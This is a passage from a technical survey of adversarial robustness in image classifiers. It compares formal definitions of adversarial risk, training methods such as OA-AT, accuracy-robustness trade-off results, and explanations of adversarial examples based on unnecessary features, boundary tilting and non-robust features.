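Other studies don't measure f*. In a survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 participants judged whether bird pictures had been altered, but someone can notice noise and still recognise the bird. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) revisits large changes that leave the network's label the same, and notes that studies of human perception haven't yet covered such changes.

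### Training that tries to follow the human label

If some changes within the budget alter people's labels and others don't, training could treat the two kinds differently. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* tries this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. A frog altered that much can look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still trains the classifier to answer "frog". Doubling the budget in one standard method cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81% to 65%.

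The proposed method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), generates each change in a way that should make it the intended kind, without using human labels for the altered pictures. It trains normally until the budget reaches 12/255, then alternates between two steps.

1. For changes that may alter the label, it runs an ordinary attack on the network. Attacks on a robust network tend to make a picture look like another class. The program then trains the network towards a mixture of two of its own predictions, one for the original picture and one for a version with a change at least as large. If these were 100% frog and 80% deer, an equal mixture would be 60% frog and 40% deer.
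2. For changes that should preserve the label, the attack also has to keep the picture close to the original by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. The program trains the network to give the altered picture the same prediction as the original.

The table compares OA-AT with AWP, the leading earlier method that used no extra training data. The researchers trained three network designs with both methods on CIFAR-10, and the table shows results for the largest.

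| CIFAR-10 test | AWP | OA-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 85.36% | 85.32% |
| Standard attacks, 8/255 | 56.17% | 58.04% |
| Attacks that usually preserve the human label, 16/255 | 30.87% | 35.31% |

The separate treatment of the two kinds of change doesn't seem to explain the gain at 16/255. When the researchers removed it from a smaller network, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 80.24% to 77.16%, but accuracy under one of the label-preserving attacks at 16/255 rose slightly, from 31.16% to 32.01%. The separate treatment mainly limited the loss of ordinary accuracy that usually comes with a large budget. Other parts of the method, such as raising the budget gradually, probably account for more of the robustness.

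OA-AT's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast pictures. In the inspected examples, a change of a given size was more likely to alter the apparent class of a low-contrast picture. ε*(x) therefore seems to vary with contrast, so a single budget for the whole dataset fits poorly.

They also treat changes of 8/255 as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at the same budget. The difference may come from the networks attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images designed to fool a robust network mislead people more easily, and the network they attacked was considerably more robust than the other.

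Ideally, the OA-AT researchers say, a network would adopt people's new label whenever a change alters it. They left this out of the goals they measured because the human labels are very hard to obtain. Their scores therefore don't show how often OA-AT avoids invariance-based errors.

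## Does the choice of formal definition change how robust a classifier is?

The certified MNIST network looks more or less robust depending on which label its answer has to match. It scored 87% against the seed images' labels but 12% against people's labels for the handmade images. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) group existing definitions by which label they require the classifier to match.

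### Three risks

A risk, in this sense, is the probability that an attacker can turn a random seed x into a failure, meaning that some x' within distance ε of x meets a given condition.

| Risk | x' is a failure if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x') ≠ f(x) |
| Corrupted instance | f(x') ≠ f*(x) |
| Error region | f(x') ≠ f*(x') |

Prediction-change risk doesn't use f*. Corrupted-instance risk treats x' as a damaged copy of x and requires the classifier to recover the label of x. This is the usual robust error if the stored label y equals f*(x). *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still defines robust accuracy this way. Error-region risk counts x' only if f is wrong about x' itself. The error region is the set of inputs on which f and f* disagree.

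An invariance-based example, such as the 3 that people read as a 5 after a 20-pixel edit, counts as a failure only under the error-region definition, because f still gives it the seed's label.

If no perturbation within the budget changes f*(x), corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk are equal. If f is also correct on every unperturbed input, prediction-change risk equals them both. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions can hold for images that look alike to people, but not that they hold in general.

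### One number as the input

The differences are easiest to see when the input x is a single number. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, let f*(x) be 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and let ε = 0.2. The range has length 2, so an interval of length 0.4 contains 20% of the seeds. For each risk, the table gives the interval of vulnerable seeds.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
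|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (threshold at 0) | 0% | −0.2 to 0.2: 20% | −0.2 to 0.2: 20% | none: 0% |
| Threshold at 0.1 | 5% | −0.1 to 0.3: 20% | −0.1 to 0.3: 20% | −0.2 to 0.3: 25% |
| Always answers 0 | 50% | none: 0% | 0 to 1: 50% | −0.2 to 1: 60% |

The perfect classifier labels the seed 0.1 as 1. If an attacker moves the seed to −0.05, the label changes to 0. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count this as a failure, although 0 is the correct label for −0.05.

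The classifier with its threshold at 0.1 is wrong between 0 and 0.1. Its error-region risk covers that interval and all points within 0.2 of it. Its corrupted-instance risk covers seeds from −0.1 to 0, which the attacker can push above the threshold. It also covers seeds from 0 to 0.3, which are already at or below the threshold or can be pushed there.

Under the prediction-change definition, a classifier that never changes its answer is perfectly robust, even if it is wrong half the time. That may be acceptable to someone who measures accuracy separately. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) postulates that robustness and accuracy are separate objectives.

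Under the corrupted-instance definition, the constant classifier has a higher risk than the other two, which have equal risk. Any threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 gives a risk of 20%, the lowest possible. A classifier with its threshold at 0.2 therefore has the same risk as the perfect one, even though it gets 10% of ordinary inputs wrong.

Only the error-region definition gives the perfect classifier a risk of 0%, but under this definition a small error can produce a large risk. A classifier with its threshold at 0.001 misclassifies one input in 2,000, yet its error-region risk is just over 20%, because every seed within 0.2 of the misclassified interval is vulnerable.

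### A classifier that looks five times as robust

Diochnos and colleagues found a much larger gap with FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm. Each input is a list of 100 random bits, and f* labels it 1 only if certain bits, say 20 of them, are all 1. FIND-S starts with the rule that all 100 bits must be 1. It drops a bit whenever it receives an input that f* labels 1 even though that bit is 0.

A random input has about a one in a million chance of having the right 20 bits all equal to 1, so the 7,232 training examples almost never include such an input. FIND-S therefore keeps its starting rule. The rule is almost always right, because f and f* both output 0 for nearly every input.

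Robustness here is the average number of bits an attacker has to change. To make f answer 1, the attacker must switch on every bit that is 0, which is about 50 of the 100. To make f wrong, the attacker only has to switch on the zeros among the 20 bits that matter to f*, which number about 10, because the correct answer is then 1 but f still answers 0. So the robustness is about 50 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions and about 10 under the error-region definition.

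The size of the gap also depends on the algorithm. Another tested algorithm limits its rules to eight bits, and its three robustness values are nearly equal when the reference has 20 or more bits.

Diochnos and colleagues also prove that when inputs are random bits, an attacker can turn a small error rate into a large one under the error-region definition by changing a small fraction of the bits, whatever the classifier and the reference. For example, if a classifier gets 1% of 10,000-bit inputs wrong, an attacker who can change about 117 bits in each input can raise the error to 50%, and one who can change about 234 can raise it to 99%. Diochnos and colleagues point out that such results don't cover images or sound, whose values are far from random.

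### Which kind of robustness can a program learn?

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions under other names, "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball". (The ball is the set of inputs within the budget.)

They object to the corrupted-instance definition mainly because a perfect classifier can fail it completely. Suppose f* depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer, so if the attacker may change one bit, a perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%.

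They prefer the error-region definition for this reason, but it requires knowledge that training examples may not contain. Suppose f* equals either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits always match in ordinary inputs. A classifier that outputs the first bit makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs in either case. An attacker can flip one of the bits so that they differ, and any classifier is then wrong under one of the two possible references. If the two references are equally likely, the classifier's expected error-region risk is at least 50%, no matter how many examples it was trained on.

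Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to every set of possible references except trivial ones. Without knowing how the inputs are distributed, no program can guarantee low error-region risk from a reasonable number of examples, even against an attacker who can change only one bit. If the bits are assumed to be random, a program can learn rules like the 20-bit one robustly, but only if the attacker's budget grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

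They also describe a difficulty that both definitions share. They start with a learning problem that no efficient program can solve, repeat each input bit many times, and append the correct answer as one extra bit. An ordinary program can get everything right by reading the last bit. An attacker can flip that bit, so a robust program has to solve the original problem. Because of the repetition, flipping a few bits doesn't change the correct answer, so the argument works with either f*(x) or f*(x').

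### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in a fairly simple setting and argued that the same happens in more complex ones. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, replied that the conflict comes from the definition of robustness. They noted that people seem to be both accurate and robust at recognising images.

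In their definition, a change is adversarial only if f was right about the seed, f* gives x and x' the same label, and f gets x' wrong. For the three classifiers of a single number, this adversarial risk is 0%, 10% and 0%. The 10% comes from seeds between 0.1 and 0.3, which an attacker can push into the stretch where f is wrong without crossing 0. The classifier that always answers 0 has no adversarial risk because all its mistakes are ordinary ones, so the definition makes sense only alongside ordinary error. Suggala and colleagues add the two together:

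total = ordinary error + λ × adversarial risk,

where λ is the weight on robustness. They prove that if f* always gives the most probable label, then any classifier with the lowest possible total is also as accurate as possible, whatever the value of λ. In the example, the perfect classifier has a total of 0.

The result changes if the definition no longer requires f* to stay the same and instead requires the classifier to repeat the seed's label everywhere within the budget. The perfect classifier's total is then λ × 20%, while a threshold at 0.2 gives 10% + λ × 10%. With λ = 2, the less accurate classifier has the lower total, 30% compared with 40%. With λ = 5, its total is 60% and the perfect classifier's is 100%, both higher than the 50% for a classifier that always answers 0.

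Suggala and colleagues prove that, for large enough λ, this conflict appears whenever every most-accurate classifier has to change its label within ε of some seeds. If at least one most-accurate classifier has enough margin, there is no conflict, even under the old definition. They checked this on points from two squares 2 units apart, with 30% label noise. Training reached the best possible ordinary error, 30%, for ε up to 1 (half the gap), but the error could rise for larger ε.

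The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between differently labelled CIFAR-10 images leave room for a classifier with enough margin, meaning that no perturbation within the usual budget changes the label it gives an image. People's own labelling lacks this margin around some test images, as Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images show.

Suggala and colleagues' own result also depends on f* being the most accurate labelling available. They consider this reasonable because people usually supply the labels. It is less reasonable when, for example, f* is a radiologist's opinion of a medical scan and the label comes from a later biopsy. The conflict then returns, since a small λ favours the most accurate classifier and a large λ favours agreement with the radiologist.

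Even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict, ordinary training may not produce a robust classifier. If the data vary in only a few of the input's dimensions, many classifiers can be equally accurate. Suggala and colleagues prove, for one model of such data, that ordinary training from a random start very probably produces a classifier that is as accurate as possible but that an attacker can fool on at least 95% of inputs.

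### When the probabilities change but the label does not

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from the training objective. Networks learn probabilities as well as labels. Suppose the true probability of "frog" is 90% for a picture and 70% for an altered version. Standard adversarial training pushes the network towards 90% for both, so a network that gave the true probabilities everywhere would not minimise the standard robust error.

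Let p be the true probabilities, q the network's, and D a measure of the difference between them. The standard error and their replacement, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), are

standard = average of max over x' of D(p at x, q at x'),

SCORE = average of max over x' of D(p at x', q at x').

SCORE is zero when the network is right everywhere, but nobody can calculate it for photographs, because the true probabilities at x' are unknown. Pang and colleagues get around this by choosing D to be a proper distance. The triangle inequality then gives

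|standard − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ standard + C,

where C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Reducing the standard error lowers the upper limit on SCORE at first. Once it falls below C, any further reduction raises the lower limit, and the network becomes too smooth. In a small artificial example where they could calculate C, SCORE began to rise at about that point.

They used squared error because plain distances worked poorly in practice. On a small CIFAR-10 network with one common training method, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 83.5%, while accuracy under attack at 8/255 stayed close to 49%. The gain supports the idea only indirectly, since the network never trained on SCORE itself. For testing, they assumed that the most probable label doesn't change within the perturbation budget and used ordinary robust accuracy, so their scores would not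 reveal invariance-based errors.

They acknowledge that a trade-off remains when training data are limited. *Robust Alignment* (2026), one of the newer attempts to reduce this trade-off, proposes another definition of adversarial risk and uses smaller changes for some training images.

Researchers still haven't settled on one definition. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) noted the lack of a universally agreed definition and worked out when several versions are equivalent. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) studies classifiers that minimise the usual kind of risk, which counts a failure whenever an attacker can push a point into the opposite class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires the true label to stay the same, so the true labelling has no adversarial examples. It also counts a seed that f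 already gets wrong as a failure with a change of zero. Under this definition, with the budget of 0.2, the three classifiers of a single number would have risks of 0%, 15% and 50%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) still list prediction change, corrupted instance and error region as alternatives, and note that the corrupted-instance definition can count failures for an ideal classifier.

### Robustness relative to a teacher

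Ma and Ying (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher*, define robustness without any budget. They separate the source of the inputs from the teacher, who labels them, and the student, which learns from the labelled examples. The teacher provides f* and the student is f. The teacher is usually a person but can be a physical process or another network, and may also answer "uncertain", much like Tramèr and colleagues' ⊥. A student is strongly robust with respect to a teacher if

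f(x) = f*(x) for every x on which the teacher is certain.

A student can therefore be robust with respect to one teacher and not another. In one of their examples, each input is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The teacher uses only the first number, and labels the input A if that number is at least 0.5, B if it is at most −0.5, and "uncertain" in between. In every training example, the two numbers are either both at least 0.5 or both at most −0.5, so the training data don't show which number determines the label. A sensible student adds the two numbers and answers A if the sum is positive.

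Every training point is at least 0.7 from the student's boundary in ℓ2, so the student is very robust by the usual measure. Yet the teacher assigns the pair (0.6, −0.9) label A, and the student assigns it label B. The training data were consistent with two different rules, as in Gourdeau and colleagues' example with matching bits.

Conversely, the perfect classifier of a single number is strongly robust, because it agrees with the teacher everywhere, but 20% of its seeds are vulnerable under the corrupted-instance definition. Ma and Ying argue that boundaries where the correct label changes suddenly are common in practice, for instance when someone judges which of two objects is larger.

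Their weaker definition covers only the inputs that a particular attack can produce. If the attack makes changes that are small in some norm, the definition resembles error-region risk but leaves out inputs the teacher is uncertain about. It doesn't conflict with ordinary accuracy, because the student never has to keep a label that the teacher has changed.

### Who labels the changed inputs?

Definitions that use f*(x') are harder to use in practice because someone has to label every changed input. Xu and colleagues could do this for malware by running each file in a sandbox. If an attack tries 100 versions of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, measuring error-region risk takes a million new labels, while corrupted-instance risk needs only the 10,000 that come with the images.

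Even then, the result would cover only the versions that the attack tried. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that a program that can get the label of any input could in principle check a whole ball if the inputs are lists of bits, but generally not if they are made of real numbers. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis that continues their work, observes that researchers have studied the error-region definition much less than the corrupted-instance one.

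Diochnos and colleagues suggest keeping the definition of risk separate from the method used to estimate it. Corrupted-instance risk may then serve as an approximation when f*(x') is unavailable, as long as nobody mistakes it for the risk it approximates. Suggala and colleagues propose replacing the human reference with a network trained on a large amount of related data. That would make labels easier to obtain, but the substitute is another classifier and may have adversarial examples of its own.

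Ma and Ying recommend that teachers explain how they classify instead of only answering questions. In their proof, the teacher checks whether the number of 1s among certain bits of the input is even. A student who can ask only how strongly a feature correlates with the labels can't always learn this rule efficiently. But a student who knows the kind of rule and can ask for the labels of chosen inputs needs only one more question than there are bits in the input.

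This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the explanation, because the successful student can also ask a more informative type of question. The negative result holds even for a program designed specifically for rules of this kind, so the difference in results comes from the type of question.

Their experiments give more direct evidence. In one, the teacher compares the first and last of 100 numbers. A student that knows only the training examples gives weight to the other 98 as well, and an attacker can exploit this. After learning which two numbers matter, the student calculates

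−2.01 × first + 1.98 × last

and takes a negative result to mean that the first is larger. It is still wrong when the first is 0.99 and the last is 1. If the teacher adds that the weights are whole numbers, the student can round them to −2 and 2, which removes the error.

In another experiment, a network had to distinguish squares from disks, but only the squares in the training images had a texture. The network learned to use the texture, so its accuracy approached 100% on similar images and 0% when the disks were textured and the squares were plain. When the researchers filtered out the texture before training, the network did almost as well on these swapped images as on ordinary ones. They knew what to filter out because they had added the texture themselves.

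## Why do classifiers separate inputs that people treat as the same?

Ma and Ying's network distinguished squares from disks by their texture, which someone sorting the pictures by shape would ignore. Wang and colleagues attribute adversarial examples in general to such mismatches between the properties a classifier uses and those its reference uses.

### Features first, then a decision

Wang and colleagues write each labelling as a function g, which extracts features, followed by a simple decision rule c:

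f(x) = c(g(x)) and f*(x) = c*(g*(x)).

In a neural network, g is every layer except the last, which makes the decision. Some neuroscience research describes human visual recognition in a similar way, with a chain of brain areas re-describing the image in stages before a simple decision.

Each labelling also has its own distance, d for the classifier and d* for the reference. These distances are between the features of two inputs, so two different images can be at distance 0.

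They call a classifier "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same label to two inputs that the reference labels alike and treats as close:

P( f(x) = f(x') | f*(x) = f*(x') and d*(g*(x), g*(x')) < δ* ) > 1 − η.

P is a probability, the vertical bar means "given that", δ* is a small distance and η is a small number. Theorem 4.4 gives the condition for this. If the classifier meets a continuity assumption, it is strong-robust exactly when inputs that are close for the reference are also close for the classifier:

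if d*(g*(x), g*(x')) < δ*, then d(g(x), g(x')) < δ, for every x and x'.

(The paper calls this a "finer topology" for the classifier. By its own definition of that term the relation runs the other way, so the inequality is the safer guide.)

The decision rule c doesn't appear in the condition, so according to the theorem, robustness depends on which features the classifier extracts, while accuracy depends on both the features and the rule. Wang and colleagues derive four cases.

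| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Some unnecessary ones, and not all of the reference's | no | no |
| All of the reference's, plus unnecessary ones | no | yes |
| Exactly the reference's | yes | yes |
| Only some of the reference's | yes | no |

The bottom row reflects the definition of strong-robustness, which covers only changes that preserve the reference label. Suppose the reference takes the sign of x₁ + x₂ and the classifier takes the sign of x₁. Moving the input from (1, 0) to (1, −3) changes the reference label but not the classifier's, which is an invariance-based error. A classifier that gives every input the same label is also strong-robust.

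### What an unnecessary feature does

The second row, a classifier that is accurate but not robust, is the one that seems to fit real networks. Take a reference that uses x₁ alone and labels the input by its sign. The classifier uses 100 other features as well, and takes the sign of

x₁ + 0.1 × (x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀₁).

Suppose that in ordinary data x₁ is always 1 or −1, and each of the other features is a tenth of x₁. The score is then always 2 or −2, and the classifier makes no mistakes on this data.

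An attacker starts from the input with x₁ = 1 and all other coordinates at 0.1, and lowers each of those coordinates by 0.21, to −0.11. The sum in the brackets is now −11, so the score is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 and the classifier changes its label. The reference label stays the same, since x₁ is still 1 and d* is 0. The input has moved an ℓ2 distance of 2.1 in the classifier's feature space.

Wang and colleagues conclude in Corollary 5.1 that a single unnecessary feature is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. With only one extra feature in the example, the score starts at 1.01, and the attacker has to lower that feature by more than 10.1 to make the score negative. The reference definition allows this change because the reference ignores the feature however far it moves, but the feature must also be able to move that far. If it can only take values between −1 and 1, as a pixel-based feature might,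 the score never falls below 0.9 and the unnecessary feature is harmless for this seed. A hundred weak unnecessary features can still be dangerous, even under a small perturbation budget.

The same idea may explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Networks trained separately for the same task tend to learn similar unnecessary features, so a change along those features affects several of them.

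### How well do the theorems hold up?

Wang and colleagues compared fast gradient sign method attacks with random noise of the same size. The table gives the accuracy of one network design on CIFAR-10, with the size of the change in steps of 1/255. The last column is for a version they trained differently.

| Change to each colour value | Random noise | Attack | Attack, after Siamese training |
|---|---|---|---|
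| 0 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 78.1% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 37.7% | 81.2% |
| 10 | 93.8% | 20.9% | 66.0% |

In one explanation, the images that the network treats as close to a seed image form a very thin ellipsoid, long in most directions and short in a few. Random noise almost never points along a short direction, but an attacker can calculate one. The ellipsoid for people may have no such short directions.

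Siamese training applies the theorem's condition directly. It penalises any distance between the network's features for an image and for a slightly noisy copy. At 8 steps the network scored 73.2% against a one-step attack, which is weak by later standards. Bartoldson and colleagues reported almost the same score, 73.71%, as a record in 2024, but against much stronger attacks. A stronger attack would probably have lowered the older score a good deal.

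The table also conflicts with one of the paper's conclusions, that a classifier that meets the continuity assumption is either strong-robust or vulnerable at almost every input. The network in the table is neither, because the attack with a change of 1 fools it on only some of the images.

The problem probably lies in the continuity assumption, which requires inputs that are close in the classifier's feature space to share a label with probability 1. The paper's definition allows the distance that counts as "close" to vary by input, and most classifiers satisfy it. For example, an input 0.05 from a threshold keeps its label under any change smaller than 0.05. But the proofs use one distance δ for all inputs, and if the data extend right up to the threshold, some inputs are closer to it than δ, however small δ is.

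The previous section's one-number classifier, with its threshold at 0.1, shows how much this matters. It uses the same feature as the reference, whose threshold is at 0, so according to the third row of the four cases it should be strong-robust. But among pairs of inputs less than 0.2 apart with the same reference label, about 4% lie on opposite sides of 0.1, so the classifier gives them different labels. The probability in the definition is therefore about 96%, although under the theory it can only be 0 or 100%.

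The proof of the "only if" half of Theorem 4.4 also wrongly assumes that a classifier must give different labels to two inputs that are far apart in its features. A classifier that always gives the same label is a counterexample, because it can extract any number of unnecessary features and then ignore them. The decision rule therefore matters, since a feature is dangerous only if the rule gives it weight.

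Corollary 5.2 states that if the classifier and the reference share a feature space and both measure distance with norms, the classifier is strong-robust, whichever norms they use. This is a fact about topology. In a space with n dimensions, a small ℓ∞ change always means a fairly small ℓ2 change, because

ℓ2 size ≤ √n × ℓ∞ size,

and a proof that may choose δ* as small as it likes needs nothing more. An attacker with a fixed budget is in a different position. On a CIFAR-10 image, where n is 3,072, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74. A network that withstands every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 has a guarantee against ℓ∞ changes of only about 2.3/255.

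A classifier and a reference labelling that use the same features can still disagree if they weight them very differently. Suppose the reference takes the sign of a + b and the classifier takes the sign of a + 1,000b. At a = 1 and b = 0.01, both scores are positive. Lowering b by 0.02 changes the reference's score from 1.01 to 0.99 and the classifier's from 11 to −9, so only the classifier's label changes.

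Wang and colleagues also assume that the reference labelling has no noise, and leave noisy references to future work. Participants in Sharif and colleagues' study gave unaltered CIFAR-10 images their usual label only 91% to 93% of the time, so for photographs, whether f*(x) = f*(x') depends on who labels them.

A narrower guarantee is still useful. If every change that is small for the reference moves the classifier's features by less than δ, and the seed lies more than δ from the classifier's boundary, none of these changes can alter the classifier's label.

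### Boundaries that tilt away from the data

The framework describes what happens when a classifier gives weight to features that the reference ignores, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a classifier. In the example, the 100 extra features always had the same sign as x₁, so they were good evidence for the label, but they could also have been unrelated to it.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) starts from the idea that ordinary images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images. The boundary between two classes has to separate the images in that part, but it also extends beyond that part, where no training images limit its direction.

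If a corner pixel z is 0 in every ordinary picture, a classifier that takes the sign of x₁ and one that takes the sign of x₁ + 10z give every ordinary picture the same label. But the second boundary is tilted 84 degrees from the first. A picture with x₁ = 1 and z = 0 is at distance 1 from the first boundary and only 0.1 from the second. An attacker can flip the second classifier's label by changing z by −0.11, even though z carries no information about the class in ordinary pictures.

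The tilt barely reduces accuracy even if z varies slightly. Tanay and Griffin consider data that follow a bell curve in each of two directions, with a million times less variance in one than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the direction with little variance changes the label the classifier gives to only 0.2% of the data, so you can't detect a tilt like this from accuracy on ordinary images.

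One proposed explanation is overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set. In one test, each image had a left half of random noise and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. To change its label, an attacker had to turn the black half white, which also changes the label people would give. The researchers then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. When training forced the classifier to fit every noise image too, its boundary tilted sharply, and barely visible noise was enough to fool it. With regularisation, a setting that discourages such exact fits, the boundary stayed within about 3 degrees of its ideal position.

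On handwritten 3s and 7s, the tilt angle ranged from 4 degrees with strong regularisation to 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at a moderate tilt between these extremes. Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguish tilts that improve accuracy from tilts that only fit chance patterns in the training data. These experiments all use linear classifiers, so they are much weaker evidence about deep networks.

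Tanay and Griffin also reject what was then the most widely accepted explanation, the argument in Goodfellow's 2014 paper that many tiny changes add up when an input has many dimensions. They answer that the score from the unaltered input also grows with the number of dimensions. When they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, an attack still needed an average change of roughly 0.16 per pixel.

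The example with extra features is similar. With 100 extra features, the attacker has to lower each by 0.2 to reach the boundary. With 10,000, the ordinary score is 101, and the attacker still has to lower each by 0.101. The required change never drops below 0.1, the point at which the extra features stop supporting the correct label.

### Features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the extra features often carry real information. A feature here is any function h that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With the label y written as 1 or −1,

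usefulness = average of y · h(x),

robust usefulness = average of the minimum of y · h(x + Δ) over all allowed changes Δ.

A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive and its robust usefulness is negative. In the example with 100 extra features, x₁ and each extra feature have a usefulness of 1 after scaling. If the attacker can change each raw feature by up to 0.21, the robust usefulness of x₁ is 0.79, and that of each extra feature is 10 × (0.1 − 0.21) = −1.1.

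Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the label, so it doesn't favour x₁ over other predictive features. Similarly, the fonts in Xu and colleagues' PDF study predicted the label well but had no effect on the exploit.

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
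2. They picked a new class for each training image and altered the image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2, until the network gave it that class.
3. They replaced the image's label with the new class. A picture that people see as a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

They repeated this with Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes of animals, and an ℓ2 limit of 3.

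| Training set | Correct on CIFAR-10 test images | Correct on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class given the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the bottom row, a network that relied on the features people see would have learned to label every dog as the next class, and would have scored close to zero. The newly trained network classified 43.7% of real photographs correctly, compared with the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned something about real cats from altered pictures of other things.

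This result counts against the corner pixel as a full explanation. If the attack had worked by changing a pixel that is 0 in all ordinary pictures, the newly trained network would have learned to rely on that pixel and would have been useless on the test images. Ilyas and colleagues make this argument against the view that adversarial examples come from boundary tilting caused by overfitting. The argument has less force against the tilts that Tanay and Griffin say improve accuracy, which are nearly the same as useful, non-robust features.

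A second experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, the team took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same internal features as the training image. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way.

| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images | Attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
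|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary training on adjusted images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Same procedure, but matching an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, and the third row shows that the adjustment procedure alone didn't cause the improvement. The method can't replace adversarial training, because it needs an adversarially trained network and loses most of that network's robustness.

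Ilyas and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that the choice of distance doesn't matter. They study two classes that follow bell curves with the same spread and opposite averages. If the attacker pays a penalty C on the ℓ2 size of the change, the extra loss that the attack causes is the sum, over the directions of the data, of

(1 + 1/(C × variance − 1))² − 1.

For example, with two directions and C = 4, the extra loss is about 1.6 when the variance is 1 in each direction, and about 3.4 when the variances are 1.5 and 0.5. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions, so that the data's natural measure of distance matches the attacker's. As in boundary tilting, the classifier is vulnerable along directions with little variance.

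### Adversarial examples that are plain errors

*A Discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features"* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects several replies to that paper, along with its authors' answers.

Goh asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) whether the altered images contain faint traces of features that people do use. For example, an attack that pushes a dog towards "airplane" might make the picture slightly bluer. Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered sets using only ten features that provably withstand small changes. With random new classes, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so some of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet figure.) With shifted classes, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% from the shifted classes is therefore the better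 evidence, though Goh's linear test could have missed subtler traces.

Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treats the result as distillation, in which one network learns to copy another. The altered images carry what the first network has learned about cats, and that network is good at recognising cats. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the second network has a different design, so it can't be copying the first one's weights. It may be copying the features, which is what they claim happens. They add that ordinary training could also count as distillation, from the people who labelled the images.

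The most damaging reply to the paper's title came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran designed an attack that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same task, keep giving the correct label. At each step the attack lowers the sum

target network's loss on the wrong label + average loss of the ten others on the correct label.

This should remove any pattern that networks in general associate with the wrong class. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted classes. In the table, "standard" is the usual attack and "isolated" is the new one.

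| Attack | Fools the target network | Also fools a new network | Retrained network gives the true class | Retrained network gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, isolated | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, isolated | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The isolated attack succeeds almost every time, but a new network trained on its images learns nothing about the true classes. The new network relies on what people can see and labels dogs as the next class, as it was trained to. These adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network and carry no information about the classes that other networks can use.

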